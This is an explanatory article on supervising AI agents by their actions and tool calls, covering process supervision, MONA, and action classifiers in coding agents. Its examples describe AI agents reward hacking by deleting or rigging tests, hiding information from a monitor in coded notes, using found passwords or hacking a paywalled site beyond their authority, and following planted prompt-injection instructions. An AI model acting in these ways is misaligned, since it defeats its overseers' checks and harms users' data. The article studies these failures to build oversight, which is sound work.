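# Supervising an AI agent's actions and tool calls instead of its reasoning

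## What it means to grade an agent's actions rather than its thoughts

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by searching files, running commands, fetching web pages or sending messages. Whoever trains or runs an agent can judge the outcome of the task, the reasoning the model wrote down along the way, or the actions it took. In action-level supervision, a person, a rule or another model scores each action, or allows or blocks it, without considering the written reasoning. Developers have reason to work this way when they cannot see the reasoning, do not trust it, or have decided not to supervise it.

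### One task, step by step

Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to the company's coding agent Claude Code, uses adding a like button as its sample task. An attempt could go as follows, with some details invented.

| What happens | Term | Does action-level supervision judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a like button under every post on a blog | Request | No |
| The model writes to itself that the page template is probably in the "views" folder | Thought | No |
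| The model asks a search program for files that mention posts | Tool call | Yes |
| The search program returns four file names | Environment response | No |
| The model adds a button and a counter to one of the files | Edit | Yes |
| The model runs the blog's tests | Tool call | Yes |
| The test program reports that every test passes | Environment response | No |
| The model tells the user that the button is ready | Message | Yes |

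A *tool call* is a structured request that a model writes to make software do something. The model only produces text, so a separate program reads the request, carries it out, for example by running a search or changing a file, and returns the result as text. A *step* is one unit of behaviour that somebody grades or approves as a whole, usually one tool call, edit or message, so the table contains four steps. The *thoughts*, or chain of thought, are the text that the model writes to itself before acting. The *trajectory* is the whole sequence of steps and environment responses in one attempt.

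In the cycle behind such a task, the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats until the task is complete, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, though these phases can overlap. OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs on a similar loop, which InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) treats as common to all AI agents. Real trajectories can be much longer than the one in the table. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before handing control back to the user.

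The loop makes it practical to supervise actions, because somebody can read, record, score or refuse the model's request before other software carries it out. A thought, however alarming, changes nothing outside the model until it leads to a tool call or a message.

Much agent training uses reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing the next action, given everything it has seen so far. A *reward* is a number that a grader attaches to what the agent did. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, often with later ones discounted: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model so that trajectories with a high return become more likely. A step that gets no reward itself therefore also becomes more likely if large rewards tend to follow it. This is how an agent can learn to search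 files before editing them, or to set up a trick that brings a reward ten steps later.

### Outcome supervision and process supervision

Suppose the grader runs the blog's tests at the end and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. This is *outcome supervision*, in which the reward depends only on how the task ends. It takes little effort, and for many coding tasks a simple program can do it. But an agent that got the tests to pass by deleting the one that failed would also get a reward of 1. *Process supervision* gives feedback on the steps along the way, so a grader could penalize the deletion itself.

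The early experiments on the difference used school mathematics rather than agents. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained language models at DeepMind on grade-school word problems and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose written solution contains a wrong step. Final-answer error was similar for the two approaches, at 23.5% for a model trained only on whether its answers were right and 22.3% for one trained to imitate complete human solutions. Trace error was 19.8% for the first model and 11.4% for the second. The trace-error figures are rough because the human raters disagreed a good deal, but the gap remained when the researchers used another model to pick the best of many attempts. In one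 example, the outcome-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still correctly answered that a man needs 12 face masks.

Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which score another model's work. One kind learned only from whether the final answer was right. To the researchers' surprise, its scores agreed more often with human judgements of the individual steps (85%) than with the final-answer labels it had learned from (77%). They warned against reading much into this, because in mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers largely rewards right steps too. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied. This is at least partly true of coding agents, which can get past a failing test by deleting it.

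*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. Human labellers at OpenAI marked the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers used these labels to train a *process reward model*, a model that scores single steps. They scored each solution by multiplying together the probabilities that its steps were correct, then picked the highest-scoring solution from a large pool. The chosen solutions were correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. The process reward model beat an outcome-trained one at every pool size, although the two models had learned from different data. Process supervision also did better in a smaller comparison that used identical data.

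This study used the supervision only to train the reward model. The model that wrote the solutions was not trained to get high step scores, so the result doesn't show what an agent would learn from long training to do so.

In both studies, the graded steps were written reasoning. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented this as a safety advantage, since the method directly trains a model to produce a chain of thought that people endorse. Action-level supervision also judges each step, but the steps are actions rather than reasoning. Uesato and colleagues had already noted in a footnote that the distinction between process and outcome applies to any sequence of actions, and that they spoke of reasoning steps only because word problems contain no other kind.

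A line of algebra is right or wrong as it stands, but the value of a tool call such as a file search depends on what the agent does with the results. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes in its review of earlier work that it is often unclear whether an action is correct, and researchers have estimated the answer from how the task eventually went. Such estimates were already common in mathematics because human labels are expensive. *LeanPRM* (2026) recounts how later methods replaced the annotators by sampling many continuations from a given step and checking how many reached the right result. This feedback is given for each step but is based on outcomes, so it can bring back some of the incentive to game outcomes that made process supervision attractive.

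### Why leave the thoughts out

Sometimes an agent's thoughts are not available to grade. A company that builds on another firm's model may receive the tool calls and messages without the reasoning behind them. Even a developer with full access can read only the part of the computation that becomes text. Uesato and colleagues noted that most of a model's reasoning happens in its activations, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes between input and output, and nobody can read those like a sentence.

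Even when an agent's thoughts are visible, they may be a poor guide to what drives its actions. The face-mask solution is a harmless example. Its arithmetic is fine but the sentences around it are nonsense, so a reader who trusted the sentences would misunderstand how the model got its answer. Uesato and colleagues thought this caution was especially important wherever a system might benefit from deception.

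Developers can also leave a model's visible thoughts ungraded to keep them informative. Suppose a grader lowers the reward whenever the thoughts mention deleting a test. The model can recover the reward by leaving the tests alone or by deleting them without mentioning it, and a grader who looks only at the thoughts cannot tell which habit training has produced. In a loan-review task from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a monitor checked the model's notes for references to the applicant's nationality, and under ordinary reinforcement learning the model learned to pass the information along in coded form. OpenAI took a different view of grading thoughts in 2023, when it counted direct training of the chain of thought as a benefit.

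The reason for grading actions instead of thoughts affects whether the thoughts are still useful for supervision. If the thoughts are missing or misleading, a supervisor has little besides the actions to go on. If developers leave the thoughts ungraded to protect them, someone can still read them for signs of trouble, as long as the findings don't affect the reward.

### Reward hacking in one step and in several

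Deleting a failing test is *reward hacking*, which Farquhar and colleagues define as getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. They classify reward hacks by how many steps they need.

In *single-step* reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. In sycophancy, for example, a chatbot tells a user what the user would like to hear, and the user rates the reply highly. The fault lies in the rating of that single reply.

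In *multi-step* reward hacking, an agent achieves a high return through an undesired strategy that runs over several steps, at least two of which are jointly necessary for that return but insufficient on their own. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes tests for a program and then writes the program, with the tests forming part of its grade. The agent can write valid tests that all have the same expected output, then write a program that always produces that output. Together these score very well, but the tests would gain the agent little without the program, and the program would fail a proper set of tests.

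This division matters when actions are graded one at a time. A grader who looks at the tests finds them valid, and on then looking at the program may find only that it passes. Farquhar and colleagues add that early steps can damage the means of evaluating later ones, and that reinforcement learning can arrive at strategies no human understands. They cite Move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the grandmaster Lee Sedol. The move baffled top players at the time, but they later recognised it as brilliant. This was harmless in Go because the reward for winning was exactly what the designers wanted. Under a flawed reward, an equally baffling move could be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer might have no way to tell which.

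Scoring every step does not by itself prevent multi-step reward hacking. If training maximises the return over the whole trajectory, an agent can still learn to write easy tests so that its program earns more reward later. Farquhar and colleagues observed multi-step hacks in ordinary reinforcement learning with step-level rewards. They propose MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which trains each step only on its own reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for what comes later. They state that MONA does not prevent single-step hacks such as sycophancy.

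### Where the idea came from

The proposal to judge actions by how they look beforehand is older than language-model agents. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an "approval-directed" agent, which estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer believes are good, which are not always the best ones, so the quality of its decisions is limited by whichever is weaker, the agent or the overseer. Christiano thought this limit was worth accepting because the agent's failures seemed milder than those of an agent pursuing a goal. A careless overseer would lead to careless work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to conceal the mistake.

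*The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organisation with an interest in automating literature reviews, argues for supervising AI systems by their process rather than their outcomes. Its example is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its deployment plan, although they hadn't watched many similar telescopes succeed. An AI adviser to a business could likewise learn from decisions that a careful supervisor judges good beforehand, instead of from decisions that turned out to be profitable. Ought argued that such a system could work on questions where outcomes take decades to arrive, and that it would have no outcome measure to game. The essay also acknowledges that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end on results had outperformed systems built from understandable parts.

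For Ought, a process-based system meant "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps". Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set a looser requirement. His August 2022 essay *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* describes training in which an AI produces a plan and is rewarded if the plan makes sense to people, regardless of what would happen if they followed it. To cheat, the AI would have to fool a person reading the plan, because manipulating events in the world would gain it nothing.

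In *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments, Karnofsky turned this into a procedure for an agent. The AI thinks about what to do next for up to a set maximum time, does it, and repeats. At a few randomly chosen steps, the supervisors pause the process, have the AI generate several alternatives, question it about its reasons, and rate the alternatives without knowing how any of them would turn out. They train the model only on these ratings.

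Supervisors can grade an agent's actions while seeing little or none of the thinking behind them. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines an AI that brainstorms for five hours out of human view and then proposes to send an email. The supervisors judge the proposal before anybody sends the email, and the training signal applies only to the thinking that led to that proposal. Byrnes reads this as still being process-based supervision in Karnofsky's sense, as long as the AI had no internet access or human contact during the five hours.

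Byrnes was uneasy about the label because every proposal the AI prints can also be seen as the outcome of a black-box process. He granted that the method prevents one dangerous pattern, in which an AI does something slightly harmful in the world, performs better at its task as a result, is rewarded by supervisors who didn't notice, and then takes bolder actions. He did not think it dealt with an AI that behaves well throughout training and turns on its supervisors later.

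Byrnes and Karnofsky also disagreed about whether the isolation is essential. In a reply, Byrnes described an AI with open internet access whose task is to design a cheaper LiDAR unit, a laser sensor for cars. While "thinking", it hacks a website to read a paywalled textbook on manufacturing costs, then proposes an excellent first step. When the auditors see the proposal and reward it, they also reward the hacking. Karnofsky answered that one could restrict the AI's access while it generates alternatives for an audit and leave it unrestricted the rest of the time.

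Much of this dispute depends on what counts as a step. If each tool call is a step, the break-in is an action that a grader can see and mark down, and only the computation between tool calls goes unobserved. But the grader then has far more steps to judge, many of which mean little on their own.

### Scoring a step and stopping a step

One purpose of judging an agent's actions is to train it. A *grader* scores an action, and the score changes what the agent tends to do later. The grader can score a sample of actions instead of all of them, as in Karnofsky's audits, and can spend hours on a single one. One wrong score among thousands does little harm, but if the grader consistently makes the same error, the agent learns to exploit it.

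When the agent is in use, a *reviewer* allows or blocks a step before it runs. Anthropic's developer tools, for instance, let the developer control which tools an agent may use and with what permissions. Blocking a command stops it from running but need not change the agent's policy. Good average performance isn't enough for a reviewer, because a single approved command can wipe a database. Two rates measure a reviewer's performance. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Lowering one tends to raise the other. Both the grader and the reviewer stand in for an *overseer*, the trusted party whose judgement they should reflect.

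Both have less information than they would with trustworthy access to the agent's reasons. A request to open a file of passwords looks the same whether the agent needs to test a login page or is starting something nobody asked for. The loss is probably negligible for the like button, since the four steps are easy to read and undo. It should grow when a trajectory runs to hundreds of tool calls, when an action's purpose becomes clear only much later, or when the agent plans better than its overseer can follow. The open question is how much safety remains under those conditions if supervisors judge only the actions.

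## Choosing the size of a step and what the grader sees

The like-button table counted each tool call, edit and message as a step, but a supervisor could divide the work into smaller or larger steps. Farquhar and colleagues end a step when the agent receives a reward, or a response from its environment that it could take into account in what it does next. An agent that sends three commands in one tool call gets one response and cannot react to the first command's result before the third runs, so the three commands form a single step. The same commands sent in separate calls form three steps, which the researchers suspect are harder to evaluate than one step of similar length, because the evaluator must consider how the agent might react to each response.

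Many environments have a natural step size, such as one turn of dialogue or one request to a web server. Farquhar and colleagues say a step should be safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable harm, because MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside a single step. They also say it should be no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. In their test-writing task, for instance, the agent could write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers from a list. A grader can spot this by reading the program.

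How small a step must be to prevent serious harm depends on how capable the agent is. A weak agent may need a long step to do much damage. For a strongly superhuman agent, Farquhar and colleagues expect that the limit on step size could be severe and its exact value uncertain. But shrinking the step is much like shortening the optimization horizon (the number of later steps whose rewards count in training), which usually makes an agent less capable.

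### One job cut three ways

Suppose the agent needs 40 tool calls to build the like button, which must store its counts in a database. Along the way, it opens a file of passwords, loosens a test to accept any number of likes, and writes a counter that always shows zero. It then opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that other developers review before adding them to the project.

| Unit of judgement | Judgements | What it reveals | What it hides | Main cost |
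|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each tool call | 40 | The request to open the password file, before it runs | The connection between the loosened test and the broken counter | Most judgements concern harmless actions |
| The edits to each file | 5 | The exact text that the agent added and removed | The password file, and how the edited files work together | Commands need a separate check |
| The whole pull request | 1 | The loosened test beside the counter that it lets through | The password file, and anything else outside the proposed changes | The judgement comes after every command has run |

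Giving one reward for the whole pull request also removes MONA's protection within it. The pull request contains many steps by Farquhar and colleagues' definition, because the agent could react to 40 responses while making it. Training on a single reward can reinforce the loosened test together with the counter that exploits it, so preventing this depends on the grader noticing the pair.

Reviewing small steps uses up human supervisors' attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Part of this gap must exist because most individual actions are harmless. Anthropic also takes the gap as a sign that many users approve single actions by reflex and examine plans more closely.

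A grader who reviews work only in large units misses harm that leaves no trace in the finished work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, 207 of which described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. In 42% of those cases, the harm reached beyond the project to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords. Someone reviewing the pull request would be unlikely to see most of that harm.

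Late review also works only for effects that somebody can undo. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so the user can review the net result at the end. It also shows the agent what each command changed, so the agent can reverse its own mistakes. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested this self-correction without the final user review. On tasks where a tool secretly deleted or overwrote local files, harm fell from 71.6% of runs to 35.3%. On a broader set of tasks that included leaks, harm was 21.2% with YoloFS and 19.7% with no approval system. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that nobody can recall a password once the agent has sent it.

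Working systems therefore check units of several sizes. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, allows or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), file edits inside the project skip the classifier because developers can inspect and reverse them later, but shell commands, which can run any program on the computer, usually go through it. Anthropic's documentation also describes a check on larger units. When the agent commits or publishes its changes, the classifier looks for code that would send secrets elsewhere once it runs.

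Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a trade-off in when a monitor should step in. A monitor that blocks risky changes as soon as they appear will block many changes that would never have caused harm. If it waits until somebody runs or publishes a change, it has fewer chances to intervene.

OpenAI's Codex instead runs most of its actions inside a sandbox, an isolated area that limits which files and networks a program can reach, and a reviewing model judges only requests to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions went to the reviewer. The post also warns that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox in ways the reviewer never sees.

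### Judging what an action does

A supervisor who has chosen a unit still has to work out what it does, and the wording of a command is an unreliable guide. Many agent systems check commands against lists of forbidden or permitted patterns. Zhong and colleagues point out that different commands can have the same effect, and that one command can have different effects depending on its settings and surroundings. They listed this weakness as a cause in 52 of their 290 reports.

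Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge an action by its real-world impact instead of its surface text. If the agent joins several commands with "&&", which runs each command only if the previous one succeeded, the classifier treats the chain as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges the script's contents. If the script would assemble another command, the classifier infers that command from the earlier tool calls and judges it before the script runs.

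Sometimes the record doesn't show what effect an action would have. A command might delete a folder named by a variable, a placeholder whose value the program fills in when it runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier blocks the deletion if that value isn't in its input. The agent can try again with the exact path written into the command, so the classifier can check which folder would be deleted.

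This approach has trouble with code that was already in the project. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes "make clean && make", which runs instructions stored in the project. Those instructions delete only the build files in one project but delete the source code and its history in another. An approver that reads only the command cannot tell which will happen.

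The Caper system runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, cuts off the network, executes the command and withholds the output from the agent. It then condenses the execution record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any reading of protected data. A language model compares this report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason for the rejection.

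To test the idea, Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin is always a mistake. They kept the approver model the same and varied the information it received.

| What the approver reads | Information about effects | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
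|---|---|---|---|
| Command only | None | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue | Predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue | Observed by running the command | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command only | Observed by running the command | 1.0% | 0% |

Without observed effects, the approver reduced harm mainly by becoming more suspicious of everything. Seeing those effects let it tell dangerous tools from harmless ones. The excellent result for the command alone is probably due in part to the test, in which the danger was always an unrequested deletion or overwrite. Wu and colleagues note that deleting the same files can be what one user wants and a disaster for another, and telling those cases apart requires seeing the user's request.

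Running a command before judging it has limits. Restoring a snapshot cannot reverse effects outside the workspace, which is why Caper blocks the network. A tool may also behave differently the next time it runs. A reviewer can use this method more easily than a grader who trains an agent with MONA, because approval in MONA must not depend on the observed results of an action.

### What the grader may read

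Besides the tool call itself, a grader or reviewer could read the user's messages, the results of earlier tool calls, and the agent's own words. At launch, auto mode's classifier read only the user's messages and the tool calls, because Anthropic deliberately removed everything else.

The classifier was not shown the agent's words, so that the agent could not talk it into a bad decision. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a server definitely belonged to the agent, and the classifier might believe it. Farquhar and colleagues see a similar risk in training. Letting an agent explain why its action is a good idea doesn't undermine MONA's protection against multi-step hacks, but it can make single-step hacks more likely, since a persuasive explanation may win approval for an action that doesn't deserve it.

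Tool results carry a different danger, *prompt injection*, in which somebody plants instructions in a file or web page, hoping an AI system will follow them. A classifier that never reads these instructions cannot be misled by them. Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs the tool results. Suppose a file contains instructions to send the project's passwords to a website for "validation", and the agent tries to do so. The classifier can tell that the user never asked for this without knowing what prompted the agent to try it.

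The classifier often cannot determine where a detail came from. If the agent asks to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases. Anthropic accepted this limitation to make the classifier more resistant to prompt injection.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs on overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised, for example by using a password it found. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching these actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. When shown only the tool calls, the classifier let through the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users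 had plainly asked for. Anthropic chose to show it the tool calls and the user's messages.

The evidence behind this choice is limited. The test set held only 52 real actions, and Anthropic published the ranking of the alternatives without their error rates. It also reported only the combined effect of adding the agent's messages and the tool results, so it is unclear whether one of them caused most of the decline in the grader's performance.

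Wu and colleagues' approver let less harm through when it read the full dialogue than when it read the command alone. This seems to support the opposite conclusion, but the two tests posed different problems. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as giving more permission than it did. It could not make that mistake if it had no user messages to read. In Wu and colleagues' tasks, the danger lay in code that the command called, and earlier tool results could help reveal it if the agent had already looked at that code.

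OpenAI shows its reviewer more. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It can also run read-only lookups, though it rarely does. With this context, it could trace "job abc123" to an earlier list of jobs, but it is also exposed to hostile text in the results and persuasive text from the agent. Like Anthropic's classifier, it does not read the agent's hidden reasoning.

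Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the feature, warned that risky actions might get through if the classifier had too little information about the user's environment. Apollo Research then tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment, and by August 2026 its miss rate on these attacks had fallen from 12% to 7%.

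The classifier now receives the project's current status from Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, before a Git command that could discard unsaved work. The status shows whether there is any such work to lose. The classifier now also checks whether code is being sent to a public, private or trusted destination, because sending it to a public repository may be a leak even when sending it to the team's private one is routine. It has explicit rules about where secrets and confidential information may go.

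These additions give the classifier particular facts without showing it every tool result. Claude Code runs the Git status check itself, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. According to Anthropic's documentation, by November 2026 the classifier also read CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project, and no longer received calls for searches and other read-only lookups.

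The classifier checks the conversation for a user's instruction, such as "don't push", before each decision, so it can lose the instruction when Claude Code condenses a long session to save space. It also treats a repository as private unless the repository's address or something in the conversation indicates otherwise, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. If the agent runs a command to find out, the classifier normally receives the command but not its output, so the user may have to state that the repository is public.

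## Scoring each action during training

After deciding how large a step is and what the grader may read, a developer has to score each step. A reviewer can focus on the few actions that look risky, but training requires scores for many thousands of steps, most of them routine. Developers can get these scores in five main ways.

| Source of the score | What it needs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
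| Match with a reference action | A worked example of the task, with a good action at every step | It marks down good actions that differ from the example |
| Human labels | People who understand the tools well enough to mark each step | Labelling is slow and expensive, and agents' trajectories are long |
| A general model prompted to judge steps | A capable model and written grading instructions | Its judgements can be unstable, and the agent can learn to exploit its regular mistakes |
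| A model trained to score steps | Many labelled steps from similar tasks | It often fails on tools unlike those in its training data |
| Playing the task out many times | An environment that can restart from any step, and a test of success | It is expensive and noisy, and some actions cannot be undone |

Researchers use the term process reward model for both kinds of grading model in the table.

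Playing a task out gives the score with the clearest meaning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, define the value of an action a in a situation s as

V(s, a) = Pr(y = 1 | s, a),

where y = 1 means that the agent eventually completes the task. A developer can estimate this by taking the action, letting the agent finish the task several times and counting how often it succeeds. For the like-button job with 40 tool calls, eight attempts from every step would take more than 6,000 extra calls. Eight attempts also give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of success is one half, the estimate will typically be off by about 18 percentage points. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, add that agents do things like send emails, which a developer cannot take back in order to try again. And because these scores come from outcomes,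 a step that sets up a successful hack gets a high one.

Oh and colleagues propose a score that needs no extra attempts. Reinforcement learning starts with one version of a model and produces another, and their method compares how likely the two versions are to take the same action:

A(s, a) = β log [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)]

Here π is the trained model, π₀ is the earlier version, and β is the strength of the training penalty for moving away from π₀. They prove that if training has found the best policy under that penalty, A equals the action's *advantage*, which is how much higher its expected return is than that of the model's average choice in the same situation. In their tests, this score was better than purpose-built reward models at predicting which attempts would succeed. But it can only reflect the reward used in training. If that reward favoured deleting failing tests, the trained model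 will delete them more often than the earlier version did, and deletion will score highly.

Li, Zhang and colleagues train a separate model to compare two tools an agent could use next. Some of its training examples come from logged attempts in which agents chose differently at a similar point. Others come from a simulator that doesn't run real tools, or from a language model that predicts how the attempt would continue after each choice.

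### Matching a reference action

*DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) scores each step against a reference. The agent solves mathematics problems by writing a thought and then a short program, reading the program's output, and repeating this until it gives an answer.

To produce the references, one model plans each step from a known written solution, and a second model writes the thought and the code. At random points, the researchers corrupt the code or replace its output with a false error message, such as a timeout, so the examples also show how to recover from failure. The agent first learns to imitate about 8,000 of these trajectories, then trains with reinforcement learning on a different set of problems.

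For this second stage, He, Ding and colleagues cut each reference trajectory into separate exercises. In the exercise for step 5, the agent sees the problem and the first four reference steps, then writes its own thought and action. Its reward is

r = F × S,

where F checks the format and S measures how similar the action is to the reference action. F is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 if it does not. The layout is a thought followed by code, or a thought followed by an answer at the last step. The similarity is

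S = 2M / (|a| + |a*|),

where |a| and |a*| are the lengths of the agent's action and the reference action, and M is the total length of the stretches of text that they share. S is 1 for identical actions and 0 for actions with nothing in common.

The format check requires a thought, but the thought's content doesn't affect the reward. He, Ding and colleagues left the content unscored so that the agent could reason in different ways, as long as it arrived at the right action.

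S is weak because it compares text instead of effects. Suppose the reference action is `print(3*4)`, which has ten characters. The program `print(4*3)` gives the same result, but only eight of its characters match the reference, so it scores 2 × 8 / 20 = 0.8. The program `print(3+4)` prints 7 instead of 12, but nine of its characters match, so it scores 0.9. The same formula applies to final answers, so an agent that answers 13 when the reference is 12 still scores 0.5.

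### One update worked by hand

DeepTool uses these scores to train the agent with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The agent writes several candidate outputs for the same situation, and GRPO rewards each one according to how it compares with the others. Suppose the agent writes four candidates for the exercise above, and the last one does not mark where the agent's thought ends.

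| Candidate tool call | F | S | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print(3*4)` | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.82 |
| `print(4*3)` | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.32 |
| `print(3+4)` | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.57 |
| `print(3*4)` after an unclosed thought | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.70 |

The mean score is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0) / 4 = 0.675, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is 0.396. Each candidate's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The first candidate's advantage is (1.0 − 0.675) / 0.396 = 0.82.

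Training then makes the candidates with positive advantages more likely and the one with a negative advantage less likely. In this example, it reinforces the wrong sum more than the correct program with its numbers reversed. Such accidents may largely cancel out over many exercises, but they show how much the scores depend on the wording of the reference.

The update also changes the thoughts, even though they are left out of the score. GRPO applies a candidate's advantage to every token, or small piece of text, that the agent wrote, including those in the thought. If the agent reasoned before `print(3+4)` that it should add the numbers, that reasoning becomes more likely along with the action. Pressure on the actions can therefore affect the thoughts too. Two safeguards limit each update as a whole. One caps how much the probabilities can change at once, and the other penalizes drifting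 too far from the starting model.

DeepTool's results are good, but most of the headline gain came from imitation, before training used the step scores. He, Ding and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It solved 3.2% of them at first, 38.3% after imitating the reference trajectories and 40.4% after reinforcement learning with the step scores. The step scores helped more on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, raising accuracy from 70.4% to 84.7%. On the AMC, another competition, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 64.0%. A second model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 35.0% to 30.0% on the 2025 AIME.

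The main comparison doesn't include an agent that started from the same imitation stage and then learned from final answers alone, or one whose thoughts were also scored. So the experiment shows that training on action scores can work, but not how it compares with either alternative.

### Judging actions that never run

Several different clicks on a website may be equally good, so a single reference action is a poor standard. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reference action with a judge model. Its agents use screenshots of a web browser to decide where to click and what to type.

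Training alternates between two stages for ten rounds. In the first stage, the agent attempts 256 tasks on live websites, taking up to 20 steps on each, and the researchers save the situations it reaches. In the second, the agent returns to each saved situation and proposes several new thoughts and actions, but none of the actions are run. The judge sees the task, the earlier actions, the proposed action and the screenshot, marked where the agent would click. It passes the action if the target is on the screen, the action doesn't repeat earlier work, and the action helps with the task. A pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, and GRPO uses these scores to update the agent.

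The actions never run, so their results cannot influence the scores. MONA places the same condition on approval. He, Yang and colleagues avoided running the actions for a more practical reason, because live websites are slow and running every candidate would have made training much more expensive.

DeepTool and PRO-CUA, both from May 2026, adjust each step using only that step's own score. DeepTool's agent always practises from the reference trajectory, so it learns to recover only from mistakes that the researchers inserted there. PRO-CUA's agent practises from situations it reached by itself, including dead ends.

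This also lets PRO-CUA learn from failed attempts. Matching requires a trajectory known to be good, so a developer who relies on it has to discard failures. A judge can still recognise a sensible click in an attempt that went wrong later. He, Yang and colleagues did drop attempts that ran out of steps before the agent gave an answer, because agents occasionally got stuck on one page and produced many near-identical steps.

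The table compares PRO-CUA with two other ways of training the same starting model, Qwen3-VL-4B. One trained the agent to imitate its own successful attempts, and the other scored each step on whether it matched the actions in those attempts. The figures are the share of tasks completed on three sets of web tasks, as judged by GPT-5.

| Training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
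| None | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Imitating successful attempts | 29.7% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
| Matching actions from successful attempts | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| Judge model (PRO-CUA) | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |

Matching did slightly better on Online-Mind2Web. With a larger starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the judge came out ahead on all three sets.

Most of the advantage on WebVoyager seems to come from the additional data. When He, Yang and colleagues let the judge score only situations from successful attempts, the 4B agent completed 36.6% of the tasks, compared with 34.7% for matching. It completed 42.4% when training could also use failed attempts.

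The choice of judge made little difference to the trained agents' performance. GPT-5 mini was strict, with an average score of about 0.5, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B averaged above 0.7. Agents trained on the same data with these two judges completed 36.8% and 36.6% of the tasks, respectively. GRPO helps explain this because it compares candidates only within a group. If one candidate in four passes, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all four pass, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that situation. A lenient judge therefore leaves the agent with fewer situations to learn from, but the agent can still learn from the rest.

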